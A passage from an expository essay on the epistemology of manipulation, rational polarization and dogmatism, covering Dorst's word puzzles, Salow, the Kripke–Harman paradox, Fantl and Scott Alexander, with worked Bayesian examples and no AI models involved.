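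Some of the ways she might end up at 0.9 are legitimate. Suppose that in a fair discussion he has a 0.2 chance of making a good case and raising her credence to 0.9. Otherwise he will make a poor case and lower her credence to 0.025.

| What happens at dinner | Probability | Her credence afterwards | What her evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| He manipulates her | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fair discussion, good case | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
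| Fair discussion, poor case | 0.56 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Average | | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If she knew now only that she would come home 0.9 confident, her credence should be 0.42, the average of 0.2 and 0.9 weighted by the probabilities in the first two rows. Dᵣ is therefore 0.48. Becoming convinced would be some evidence that the scheme is sound, but much weaker evidence than she would think at the time.

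Huttegger's second argument for reflection is based on accuracy instead of bets. He proves that if your later credences will violate reflection, some correction based only on those credences would make them more accurate, by your present estimate. The saver's expected Brier score is 0.16 if she stays at home and a worse 0.22 if she goes to dinner. If she could go to dinner and treat a credence of 0.9 as 0.42, her expected score would be 0.12.

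### Would you have been convinced anyway?

When the promoter manipulates her, the saver becomes convinced whether or not the scheme is sound, so her conviction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her credence. This suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether the same conversation would have left her just as convinced if the claim were false. Under manipulation it certainly would have. A fair discussion has a 0.9 chance of convincing her if the scheme is sound, but only a 0.025 chance if it is unsound.

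The test's answer can be a matter of degree. Raising her credence from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 36, which is justified only if she was 36 times as likely to end up this convinced if the scheme is sound as if it isn't. Over all the ways dinner might go, her chance of ending up this convinced is 0.93 if the scheme is sound and 0.32 if it isn't. That ratio is only 2.9, which supports a credence of 0.42.

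This covers drugs, hypnosis, flattery and pressure, as long as they work equally well for true and false claims. It also covers unintended distortion, for example if the saver is more trusting when she is tired.

But "the same conversation" can't mean the same words. Suppose an honest astronomer convinces a doubtful student that a planet can take longer to spin once than to orbit the sun. Her explanation might have convinced him even if the claim were false, but then an honest and competent astronomer wouldn't have given it. A student who imagined hearing the same words either way would wrongly suspect her of manipulating him.

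He would also trust the clever arguer who sells boxes too much. The blue stamp is evidence of a diamond, but the arguer had enough features to choose from that he would have found something else to praise about an empty box, and a trusting buyer would have been just as convinced. So when a listener imagines that the claim is false, she should keep the speaker and his methods the same but let his words change.

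You can use the test to check whether your being convinced is good evidence for the claim, but not whether the speaker treated you fairly. The prosecutor passes it even though he chose the investigation to suit himself, because the judge's credence rises exactly as far as it should when she convicts on his evidence. Someone who hypnotized people into believing only true things would pass too.

It is also hard to apply to mathematics, because it isn't clear what would have happened if a theorem had been false. You can ask instead whether the speaker could have used the same methods to convince you of a false one.

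### Why it may be too late to ask afterwards

If the saver comes home 0.9 confident, there is a 0.68 chance that the promoter manipulated her. She can work this out before dinner, but she may not believe it afterwards, because he may also have changed her opinion of him. She may sincerely believe that she would have seen through an unsound scheme. Persi similarly changes your opinion of him when he makes you certain that he knows how the coin landed.

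Someone who took LSQ and heard the voice from the clouds would be even worse off. She could apply the test carefully and conclude that God wouldn't have told her she could fly if it weren't true.

She may not notice that her credence has changed. Rescorla stresses that people make mistakes about their own beliefs, through exhaustion, drink, self-deception or someone else's influence. His example is a defence lawyer who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident of it. Similarly, the saver might sign the contract while still thinking of herself as a sceptic.

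People can sometimes correct for this if they have evidence from outside the conversation. In an example Rescorla borrows from Roush, a witness to a crime is very confident that John did it. If she has good evidence that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident, she can reasonably trust her own credence less. The saver would need similar evidence about people who have had dinner with the promoter.

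### Writing it down beforehand

Since the saver can judge the risk better before dinner, she could write down beforehand her credence, her estimate of the chance that he will manipulate her, and what would justify changing her mind. For example, she might decide to become 0.9 confident only if she sees audited accounts and confirms them with the auditor herself. If she came home convinced without doing both, she would go back to 0.2.

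How much this helps depends on how well her conditions separate good arguments from manipulation. If she got confirmed accounts whenever he made a good case in a fair discussion, and never otherwise, her expected Brier score would fall to 0.07, which is better than the 0.12 she would get by treating every 0.9 as 0.42.

In a version of Persi's case that Briggs describes, Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will believe him however fast he talks. By your present standards, you should be certain if he speaks slowly and only 0.5 confident if he speaks quickly. You would therefore know what to write down, and the note might stop you from treating the two cases alike.

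A diary also helps with forgetting. If you write down what you had for dinner, you can still be confident about it next year, so your later credence needn't fall to 0.1. But a diary wouldn't help the traveller to Shangri-La if the monks could forge it as easily as they replace his memories. For the same reason, the saver should keep her note where the promoter can't get at it, perhaps by giving a copy to a friend.

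She may still ignore the note. Once she is convinced, she may think whoever wrote it hadn't heard the argument yet, and sometimes that will be a good reason to set the note aside. She can't list an argument she has never thought of, and a strict rule would make her reject it however good it was. She may do better to commit to a procedure, such as waiting a week and then explaining the argument to someone who wasn't at dinner. By then the effects of wine and flattery will often have worn off, and a good argument should still convince her. But this won't help if the distortion lasts, or if the person she consults is just as easy to charm.

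She can also limit what she can do while her judgment is distorted. Ulysses expected to want to steer for the rocks, so he made sure that he couldn't. The saver could have her bank also require her sister's signature on any large payment. If the promoter manipulates her, she may still believe in the vineyard, but she won't be able to put her savings into it that night.

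## A word puzzle whose evidence is hard to read

The saver who had dinner with a promoter expected her credence to rise on average, but only because she expected him to distort her judgment. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that a person can foresee an average rise even when she will respond rationally to what she learns. His main example is a word puzzle.

Someone tosses a fair coin out of Haley's sight and shows her a string of letters, with dashes for the missing ones. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits the string, as one fits P-A-ET. If it landed tails, no word fits. Haley knows this, and she has seven seconds to look at the string before she writes down her credence that the coin landed heads.

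If Haley sees "planet", she knows that the coin landed heads. If she finds no word, her evidence is ambiguous. She may be missing an obvious one, so it is harder to know what to think. Someone who gives up on -E-RT and then hears "heart" may well feel that she should have been more confident that there was a word, since she knew it all along.

### Two models of the puzzle

Suppose Haley finds the word half the time when there is one, and never thinks she has found one when there isn't. Then there is a 1/4 chance that she finds a word, a 1/4 chance that she misses one, and a 1/2 chance that there is no word to find.

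On the standard model, when her search fails, she learns only that it failed. Her credence in heads should then be 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, whether or not she has missed a word.

Dorst thinks she can also respond to subtle hints that a string is word-like. To keep the model simple, he assumes a string is word-like exactly when a word fits it. If there is a word and she doesn't find it, her credence should rise to 2/3, and if there is no word, it should fall to 1/3. But she can't be certain whether the string is word-like, so she can't be certain which credence is rational.

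| What happens | Probability | Standard posterior | Ambiguous posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| She misses a word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

On the ambiguous model, her credence starts at 0.5 and she expects it to rise to about 0.58. It is still never less accurate than on the standard model, and it is more accurate when she misses a word. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 before the puzzle, 0.17 after it on the standard model, and 0.08 after it on the ambiguous one.

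On average, her credence moves towards the truth, rising by 0.33 if there is a word but falling by only 0.17 if there isn't.

The proof that the expected shift is zero assumes that the agent can tell what she has learned, and Haley can't. If she knew that 2/3 was the rational credence, she could work out that there is a word, because 2/3 is rational only when she has missed one. But she may know that her credence is 2/3 and still doubt that 2/3 is rational.

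### What the theorems say

Dorst uses the value of evidence to test which updates could be rational. An agent values an update if, for any decision she might face, she would now rather decide using her later credences than her present ones. This is equivalent to expecting her later credences to be at least as accurate as her present ones on every reasonable measure.

Dorst proves that if a rational person can always be sure which credences are rational, she values an update exactly when it satisfies reflection, by which he means that the expected shift is zero. But if she can be unsure, she can value updates that violate reflection. So anyone who thinks a non-zero expected shift can be rational has to give up either the value of evidence or, as Dorst does, the assumption that we can always tell what is rational.

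His test still rules out a guaranteed rise in confidence. If Haley is certain that an update she values will leave her confidence at 0.6 or more, her confidence must already be at least 0.6.

### From an average to a confident prediction

On a single puzzle, Haley can't predict whether her credence will rise or fall. Each has a 1/2 chance, and the two changes differ only in size.

Suppose she does 100 puzzles, each with its own coin. She will probably find about 25 words, miss about 25, and see about 50 strings that no word fits. Her credences in heads will add up to 25 + 25 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/3, or about 58. If she treats the coins as independent, she will be about 0.97 confident that more than half of them landed heads. Her confidence in this was 0.46 before she started, and she could have predicted the increase.

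She can't value this series of updates as a whole. If she is 0.9 confident that she will end up at least 0.9 confident of a claim, she can value the change only if she is already at least 0.81 confident of that claim. Dorst also proves that if she values each step when she comes to it, she must value the whole series. So she can make the prediction only if there is at least one step she doesn't value when she comes to it.

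In his model, forgetting is the step that fails. After each puzzle, Haley forgets the letters but keeps her credence. While she could see the letters, she wondered whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. Once she has forgotten them, she has nothing left to reassess, so the reasonable credence is the one she has. Her doubts therefore don't build up from one puzzle to the next.

Nobody who might forget something fully values her later credences, because they would do worse in bets about whatever she forgot. But it hardly seems irrational to forget what you ate last Tuesday. Dorst therefore asks only that each step should improve her decisions about the questions she ought to care about, which here are how the coins landed and which words she found. Every step passes this weaker test. With enough puzzles, Haley can be as sure as you like that she will become almost certain that most of the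 coins landed heads. (A footnote describes a way to avoid the forgetting, in which she cares only about the current puzzle at each stage. But then she never cares about the claim that she comes to believe.)

Thomas does similar puzzles for the same coins, but a word fits his string when the coin lands tails. He becomes almost certain that most of the coins landed tails. When he and Haley share their conclusions, neither has much reason to change their mind, since each already knew what the other would conclude.

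Haley's final credence is still odd. She remembers finding 25 words, and she initially expected to find half of the words there are, which suggests 50 heads. Dorst answers that she has 75 other credences, that she has no reason to lower any of them, and that together they make her doubt her original estimate. Her earlier self wouldn't accept this. Like the saver, she could write herself a note beforehand, saying that if she finds about 25 words, she should believe that about half the coins landed heads.

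### Did real people move apart?

Dorst registered his design and predictions in advance, recruited 250 people online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant saw evidence about four coin tosses. One group did word puzzles under Haley's rules and another under Thomas's.

Two more groups drew marbles instead, because failing to find a word is weak as well as ambiguous evidence, and people may react too little to weak evidence. In the marble version of Haley's rules, an urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and two that weren't black if it landed tails. A black marble shows that the coin landed heads. Any other marble should lower the credence in heads to 1/3, and the reason is clear. The standard model of the puzzle has the same numbers.

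| Average credence in heads afterwards | Haley's rules | Thomas's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% |

The gap was about 21 points with word puzzles and 6 or 7 with marbles. This difference was statistically significant, though Dorst had not planned that exact test in advance. Under Haley's rules alone, the word puzzles did not raise credences significantly more than the marbles did.

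A more direct test of the ambiguous model gave a weaker result. If people pick up hints from word-like strings, those who find no word should still be more confident that one exists when it does. Participants who said they had found nothing had an average confidence of 42% when a word fitted the string and 39% when none did, a difference that could easily be chance. Dorst suspected that people were reporting their finds unreliably, so he also tried counting only those who were 100% confident as having found a word. The averages for everyone else were then 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but he chose this definition after registering the study.

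He also points out that the experiment shows he could predict how the participants' credences would shift, which is a precondition for their predicting it themselves, but doesn't show that they could. This matters because the averages have a standard explanation. Suppose people think they will find only a quarter of the words but actually find half. A failed search should then leave them at 3/7, and their credence in heads will average 0.57, very close to the result under Haley's rules. Each would conditionalize and expect no shift, while an experimenter who knew their true success rate would expect one. The marbles don't rule this out, because participants knew the odds of drawing a black one.

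### Fishing for compliments

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, had already linked expected shifts in belief to uncertainty about one's own evidence, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines wanting to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He asks whether he could investigate in a way that he expects, on average, to give him evidence that they like him. He sets aside methods that rely on forgetting or on known flaws in his reasoning.

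Suppose a friend knows whether Salow's colleagues like him. If they do, the friend paints a white wall red, and if they don't, the friend leaves it white and shines a red light on it. Some philosophers hold that a person who sees a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red, while a person fooled by the lighting learns only that it looks red and can't tell that he has learned less. If they are right, and Salow starts at 0.5, his credence that he is popular should rise to 1 if he is and stay at 0.5 if he isn't. He can therefore expect it to average 0.75, with no risk that it will fall.

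The friend could also use an unmarked clock that Salow can read only to within a minute. The friend sets the hand to 53 if the colleagues like him, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the hand is at 53, Salow can't rule anything out. If it is at 52, he can rule out 54, one of the two positions that would mean they don't like him, so his credence that they do rises to 2/3. Any encouragement he gets from the clock is therefore misleading. If he looks at both the wall and the clock, he is certain to get encouragement from one of them.

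Salow thinks it is obvious that nobody could reassure himself in these ways. He also shows that, given some idealizations, an inquiry can be biased like this only if we can't always tell what our evidence is, and that any case in which we can't tell could be used to bias an inquiry. He concludes that we can always tell, which means that our evidence always shows whether something is part of it.

Dorst's test excludes the clock, which nobody would value looking at because it can only move Salow's credence away from the truth. It also excludes any single update that is sure to raise a credence. But the wall passes the test, and so does a word puzzle in which a word fits the string if and only if Salow's colleagues like him. On the ambiguous model, that puzzle would raise his credence from 0.5 to 0.58 on average.

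A long series of puzzles would have a much larger effect. If he has 100 colleagues, the friend could give him one puzzle for each, with a word that fits only if that colleague likes him. He could then predict that he will become almost certain that most of them like him. Before he starts, he would expect the series to make him less accurate about this, but someone seeking compliments doesn't mind that.

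This is a serious drawback of Dorst's view, though it doesn't refute it. Salow defines inquiry as gathering new evidence, and leaves open whether people could bias an inquiry they carry out entirely in their heads. Searching your memory for a word looks a lot like that kind of inquiry.

He also accepts that some readers will run his argument in reverse and conclude that biased inquiry is possible. In his view, perhaps the best reason to do so is that a rational person can believe something false. If only truths can be evidence, her false belief isn't part of her evidence, but she may have no way of telling.

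### The standard Bayesian reply

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, argues that the ambiguity comes from an unclear description of what Haley observes. The string either strikes her as word-like or it doesn't. Before she sees the string, she should have a credence in each combination of impression and outcome, and she should then conditionalize on the impression she gets.

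For example, suppose that when she finds no word, she sometimes has a hunch that there is one. She has this hunch 2/3 of the time if she has missed a word and 1/3 of the time if there is none. Her credence that there is a word should then be 0.5 if she has the hunch and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her average credence is 1/4 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 5/12 × 0.2 = 0.5. The hunch makes her more accurate than she would be on the standard model, without any expected shift in her credence.

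Dorst would say this assumes she can always tell whether she has had a hunch. Under time pressure, she tries out one non-word after another, and her confidence rises and falls. In his view, she can be sensitive to how word-like a string is without being sure that it is word-like, just as people can be humble without knowing it. He adds that the usual arguments for Bayesian updating, from accuracy, betting and decision-making, don't require her to be sure.

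*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* grants that people's beliefs may well drift predictably in practice, since nobody can track credences in every possible combination of evidence. But it treats the drift as a sign that people have made a mistake somewhere.

A commenter on the post tries to turn Haley's expected shift into a sure profit. In Dorst's model, a bookmaker would buy two tickets from her before the puzzle. He would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. For a ticket that pays $1 if it landed tails, which he would collect after her search, he would offer 42 cents, the average price she expects to put on it by then. He would have paid 92 cents in total for a certain dollar.

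But Haley has no reason to sell the second ticket for 42 cents. She thinks it has an even chance of paying $1, so it is worth 50 cents to her now, whatever she will think of it later.

The bookmaker would do better to wait until after her search and then offer whatever price she should think fair. Over many puzzles, he would pay an average of 42 cents for tickets worth 50. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit her doesn't rule this out, because it covers only bets whose terms don't depend on her later credence. But if she knew how the bookmaker set his prices, she could infer from an offer of 33 cents for the tails ticket that she had missed a word.

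Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether 2/3 can be the right credence for someone who can't be sure she is in the situation that calls for it.

In a 2022 blog post, *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz suggests a position between them. He thinks an ideal Bayesian is never unsure about her evidence, but that real people often are. For example, he can see every window on one side of the library opposite his office, but he still doesn't know how many there are. He thinks we need separate norms for people with such limits, and that nobody has a good model of them yet. On this view, Haley's drift might be the best a person can manage, but still not what ideal rationality requires.

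MIT News reported in 2025 that Dorst was writing a book about how people can reason well and still reach different conclusions.

### Foreseeing what a book or a university will do

Dorst thinks people foresee such shifts all the time. He could predict that reading Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* would make him less so. Similarly, if you decide to read only the most alarming climate reports, you can expect your estimate of future extreme weather to go up.

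Some of these cases may involve only a likely direction, which the theorem allows. The influence of a university is harder to explain that way. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Most students at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could foresee that he would come to accept the distinction at Oxford or reject it at Harvard. He couldn't have avoided the shift by changing his mind in advance, because no single credence would have matched both forecasts. Choosing Oxford also gave him no evidence about the distinction.

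On Salow's very different account of one-sided reading, someone who picks up a creationist book already expects it to contain facts that are awkward for evolution. As with the clever arguer, she should change her mind only if the case is stronger or weaker than she expected. If readers of one-sided books drift towards the authors' views anyway, he thinks it is because they don't allow enough for how the authors chose the facts.

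Dorst agrees about evidence that is easy to read, but he thinks arguments often aren't. Even after you have heard an argument, you may not be sure whether it was a good one. Suppose someone wants to convince you that Jack didn't have a gun on Monday, and compare two arguments he could use:

- Whenever Jack has a gun, it's a weekend. It was Monday, so he didn't have one.
- Every weekend, Jack has a gun. It was Monday, so he didn't have one.

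The conclusion follows in the first argument but not in the second, which leaves open that he also has a gun on weekdays. It is easier to see that the first is valid than that the second is invalid. An advocate will try to make his good points easy to recognize and his bad ones hard to recognize. People may also repeat a bad argument because it sounds good.

In one of Dorst's examples, a listener is 0.5 confident of a claim and thinks the argument for it is equally likely to be good or bad. A good argument would support a credence of 0.6, and a bad one 0.4. If the argument is good, she becomes 0.9 confident that it is good, so her credence in the claim rises to 0.58. If it is bad, she becomes only 0.6 confident that it is bad, so her credence falls only to 0.48. She therefore expects to end up at 0.53. Her credence always moves in the right direction, but a long run of arguments from one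 side would shift it far toward that side.

The effect depends on how hard she looks for flaws. If she would find any flaw that existed, her expected shift would be zero. If she would find only some of them, looking for flaws weakens the argument's expected effect on her belief and can even reverse it, because finding a flaw is clear evidence, while finding none is ambiguous.

Looking for flaws in arguments can move people's beliefs further apart, because most of us look harder at arguments we disagree with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended this habit as a sensible use of limited time. But he thinks that once you know you have it, you have to allow for it, just as someone fishing with a wide-meshed net shouldn't be surprised to catch only big fish. Dorst replies that Haley knows exactly what she is searching for and still expects her credence to rise. He also thinks people have a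 good reason to concentrate on opposing arguments, since they are better at finding flaws in them and so learn more from looking.

Dorst applies this to himself and an old friend, Dan. He went to a university in a liberal city, while Dan tended bar in a rural town. Neither had a firm view on whether guns make people safer, and both could have predicted that they would come to disagree. On Dorst's account, each got better at spotting evidence on one side without getting worse at spotting evidence on the other. They can often agree about a particular shooting or case of self-defence, but neither can remember, let alone explain, all the cases that shaped his overall view.

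Dorst calls his model of arguments speculative. If it is right, you can reasonably expect the next book from your own side to bring you closer to the truth, while also expecting a lifetime of such books to take you further from it. Deciding to be unbiased won't help much. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be accurate or unbiased didn't stop them from interpreting mixed evidence in favour of their own side, but getting them to scrutinise both sides equally did.

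## A listener who refuses to hear a convincing argument

A reader who expects a lifetime of one-sided books to mislead her could stop reading them. People also refuse to listen because they think they already know the truth or, more defensibly, because they have learned that a clever speaker can talk them into anything.

### The dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that knowing something entitles people to ignore evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published a version the following year. The argument is that if I know a claim is true, I also know that any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may ignore whatever anyone later says against it.

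The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example from Roy Sorensen in which he knows that his car is in the car park. His reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a tow truck take a car just like it. If Sorensen reasons like the dogmatist, he will conclude that Doug's report is misleading. He can dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and even his own failure to find the car, in the same way.

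Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Sorensen knows where his car is before he talks to Doug, but he loses that knowledge when he hears Doug's report, so he no longer knows that the report is misleading.

Sorensen's own reply is that he can know in advance the conditional "If Doug reports that my car has gone, his report is misleading", but that this knowledge is useless. Normally, if you know "If A, then B" and later learn A, you can infer B. Here, learning that Doug has made the report would make Sorensen stop believing the conditional.

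Suppose Sorensen is 0.98 confident that his car is in the car park. If a tow truck has taken it, there is a 0.5 chance that Doug saw this and will say so. If it hasn't, there is a 0.001 chance that Doug will mistake another car for Sorensen's and report that it was towed. Before they talk, Sorensen should be 0.99 confident that Doug either won't report a towing or will report one falsely, almost entirely because Doug probably won't report one. If Doug does, Sorensen's credence that the car is still there should fall to 0.09.

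Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that the listener has even the useless knowledge. In one example, Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also thinks that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the exam was off, it would be off. So she isn't in a position to know that all evidence against the exam is misleading. Whether you side with Sorensen or Simpson depends partly on how you read "if". The sentence about Doug is very probable if it means only that either he won't report a towing or he will be wrong, but very improbable if it means that, supposing he reports one, he will be wrong.

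### Avoiding the evidence beforehand

Harman's reply explains why Sorensen shouldn't ignore Doug's report once he has heard it. Kripke pointed out that a dogmatist could act before hearing the report. While he still knows where his car is, he could avoid Doug or take a pill that would stop him from changing his mind.

Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* answers with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. But you know that by tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, so it seems you can't rationally intend to. Similarly, if you know that ignoring the evidence will be irrational once you have it, you can't rationally intend now to ignore it. This argument works well against a resolution to ignore the evidence, but it is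 less clear that it works against the pill, because someone who has swallowed it doesn't need to do anything irrational later.

The answer is simpler for anyone who makes decisions using credences. Sorensen is only 0.98 confident, and free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of someone who will respond to it rationally, so avoiding Doug can't raise his expected payoff.

Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, looks for an answer that doesn't require probabilities, since people often act on what they simply believe. He first points out that you can't reasonably believe a claim while believing that a book contains evidence that would rightly change your mind. If you think it does, you should give up the claim before you open the book. So the puzzle arises only if you think the book might contain such evidence, and this happens less often than it seems. Someone who reads in the *Times*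 that Arsenal won would change her mind if the *Guardian* reported a defeat, but she expects it to report a win.

Salow thinks a few cases remain. Suppose you lift a suitcase, judge that it weighs about 15 kg, and believe that it weighs between 12 and 18. Someone offers to tell you whether it weighs more than 17.5. If it doesn't, you will still believe that it weighs less than 18. If it does, you will no longer be sure of that and so lose a belief that you now think is true, so it seems that finding out can only do harm.

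He proposes comparing the two choices on the supposition that finding out would make a difference, which it would only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. On that supposition, you aren't sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so you have no reason to protect your belief that it does.

### Evidence too weak to destroy knowledge

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raised a different problem for Harman in 2014. Some evidence against a claim is too weak to destroy your knowledge of it. After hearing such evidence, you still know that it is misleading, so it seems you may ignore it completely. This inference relies on a principle she calls Entitlement, that you may disregard evidence you know is misleading. She thinks Entitlement is hard to give up, and concludes that people who accept Harman's reply must either reject it or accept some dogmatism.

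*Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle* (Ye, 2015) rejects the idea that you should ignore evidence you know is misleading. If you have two equally strong pieces of evidence, one for a claim and one against it, you can reasonably suspend judgment. You are then relying on both, even though one of them must be misleading. On Ye's view, evidence matters because it makes a claim more or less likely, and it can do that even if you know it is misleading.

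Ignoring weak evidence is also risky because it adds up. Suppose ten people independently give Sorensen evidence that his car has gone, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The first report should lower his credence that the car is still there only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96, and he may well still count as knowing where it is. All ten together should lower his credence to 0.05. If he dismissed each report as it arrived because he still knew where his car was, he would never notice that the reports together make it likely that the car has gone.

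Scientists face this problem when deciding which data to discard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets, and discounted some whose measurements were far from the plausible range. When the physicist Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan hadn't reported. The philosopher Rachel Fraser finds this way of cleaning up data circular. Its defenders compare it to removing stray pieces from a jigsaw once the rest fit together. Experimenters have to throw out some bad readings, but it is much safer to do so for a reason they could have given before seeing the result, such as a faulty instrument.

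### Can you know that an argument is wrong without finding the mistake?

Many people can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that nothing moves, but they still know that things move. Jeremy Fantl's 2018 book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* extends this point to controversial questions, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone or whether people are warming the climate.

Fantl takes being open-minded about an argument to mean being willing to become less confident in your view if you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, Fantl (2024) summarizes the case against always being open-minded in three steps. First, you can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you can't fault an argument against it. Second, if a fact you know is a decisive reason to do something, you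 should do it. For example, if you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it persuade you. He therefore accepts Entitlement, and with it the dogmatist's conclusion.

Fantl's argument depends mostly on its first step. Gregory Stoutenburg explains in his review of the book that Fantl relies on the fact that unsurprising evidence is weak. It is no surprise that an amateur can't find the flaw in a technical argument, so her failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

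Suppose a woman is 0.95 confident that nobody has psychic powers, and she reads a statistical argument that some people do. She thinks such an argument would look flawless to her with probability 0.9 if psychic powers exist and 0.8 if they don't. If she finds no flaw, her confidence should fall only to 0.944. A statistician with the same prior might find an argument like this flawless with probability 0.9 if the powers exist but only 0.05 if they don't. If he finds no flaw, his confidence should fall to 0.51. So an amateur may have less reason than an expert to lose confidence. Fantl thinks the amateur sometimes needn't lose even a little, but that would be exactly right only if the argument were equally likely to look flawless to her whether or not psychic powers exist.

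Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, imagines the amateur having second thoughts. If she were an expert and couldn't find a flaw in the argument, she would have to change her mind, so she wonders why laziness should protect her opinion. Fantl replies that she can presume an expert would find the flaw. He seems to be right, as long as she has no evidence about what experts have made of the argument. If she learns that they couldn't find a flaw either, Fantl agrees that she may no longer know the argument is wrong.

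Ballantyne has a stronger objection, about where her 0.95 comes from. He agrees that you can read a clever article by scientists paid by the tobacco industry, fail to see what is wrong with it, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks this is because you know what most experts believe and why these scientists might be biased. Fantl thinks it is sometimes enough that a claim simply seems obvious. Ballantyne answers that amateurs in a technical field lack the training that would make their sense of what is obvious reliable.

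He also worries that people can't always tell whether they know something or only think they do. Fantl answers that people can misapply any true rule. For example, a dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, even though a cook who wrongly thinks a dish has no peanuts may kill someone. But the cook can read the label, whereas someone who disregards every argument against her belief has given up one of the main ways of checking whether she knows it.

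Stoutenburg thinks the book leaves readers with a choice between dogmatism and scepticism. If the dogmatic conclusion is implausible, he thinks the mistake was to grant that people know controversial claims. The choice is less stark for someone who thinks in credences, because she can be 0.95 confident, act on that for most purposes, and still adjust her confidence a little when she hears a good argument.

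Refusing to engage also affects other people. McCormick argues in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, there are good reasons to try to talk at least some believers out of them. Fantl agrees that this is possible but finds it hard to do honestly. If you pretend that a friend might convince you of a conspiracy theory, you deceive him, but if you tell him that he believes it only because he has been lonely and out of work, he will probably stop talking to you.

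### A reader who finds every book convincing

The philosopher Michael Veber treats the paradox as a question about how to conduct inquiry, and recommends a policy of following the argument wherever it leads. A friend of the blogger Scott Alexander wanted something similar, and complained that few people have the basic skill of believing a valid argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), revised from a 2013 post, Alexander explains why he came to think this would be a terrible idea.

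When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Many of them seemed to have proved their theories too, but the theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

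Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what the professors say, and if someone offers him a brilliant argument against their view, he agrees that the argument makes sense but refuses to change his mind. He calls this the correct Bayesian action, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is not evidence for or against its being true.

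He can learn quite a lot from his record about the likelihood ratio of "I found it convincing". Suppose he read five of these books, all of which convinced him and no two of which could both be right. At least four were wrong. If he had no idea beforehand how often a false book of this kind would convince him, a standard estimate is 5/6, which comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the four out of four. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 divided by 5/6, or 1.2, which assumes that true books always convince him. If he had given a theory a probability of 0.02, finding the book convincing would raise it to 0.024 at most.

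Even if the likelihood ratio for being convinced is close to 1, a gullible reader can still learn from such books when one fails to convince him. Suppose true ones would convince him 95% of the time. If he found the next one unconvincing, his credence in its theory should fall from 0.02 to 0.006.

The record also covers only books by unusually gifted writers on a subject he knew little about, and he says he trusts his reasoning in most other cases. He treats obscure claims about metabolism much as he treats pseudohistory, because they can sound very convincing even when they are wrong. But a physicist who finds every history book convincing needn't doubt her judgment about physics.

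If the listener is right that such arguments don't move him, he would lose only some time by hearing one. He has a reason to refuse only if he suspects that an argument might still move him further than it should.

### When should you refuse to listen?

Suppose a listener is 0.2 confident that a claim is true. Acting on the claim gains her 1 if it is true and loses her 1 if it is false, while doing nothing gets her 0. Acting currently has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so she does nothing.

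Someone offers to talk to her about it. A fair speaker would reveal the truth. A manipulator would leave her 0.9 confident whether or not the claim is true. Let m be her credence that this speaker is a manipulator. If she will simply act on whatever she ends up believing, a fair speaker is worth 0.2 to her, because she will act only if the claim is true. A manipulator will always get her to act, which is worth −0.6. The value of listening is therefore

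0.2 × (1 − m) − 0.6 × m = 0.2 − 0.8m

This is positive only if m is below 1/4. If she thinks manipulation is more likely than that, and she knows she won't be able to discount what she hears, she should refuse to listen.

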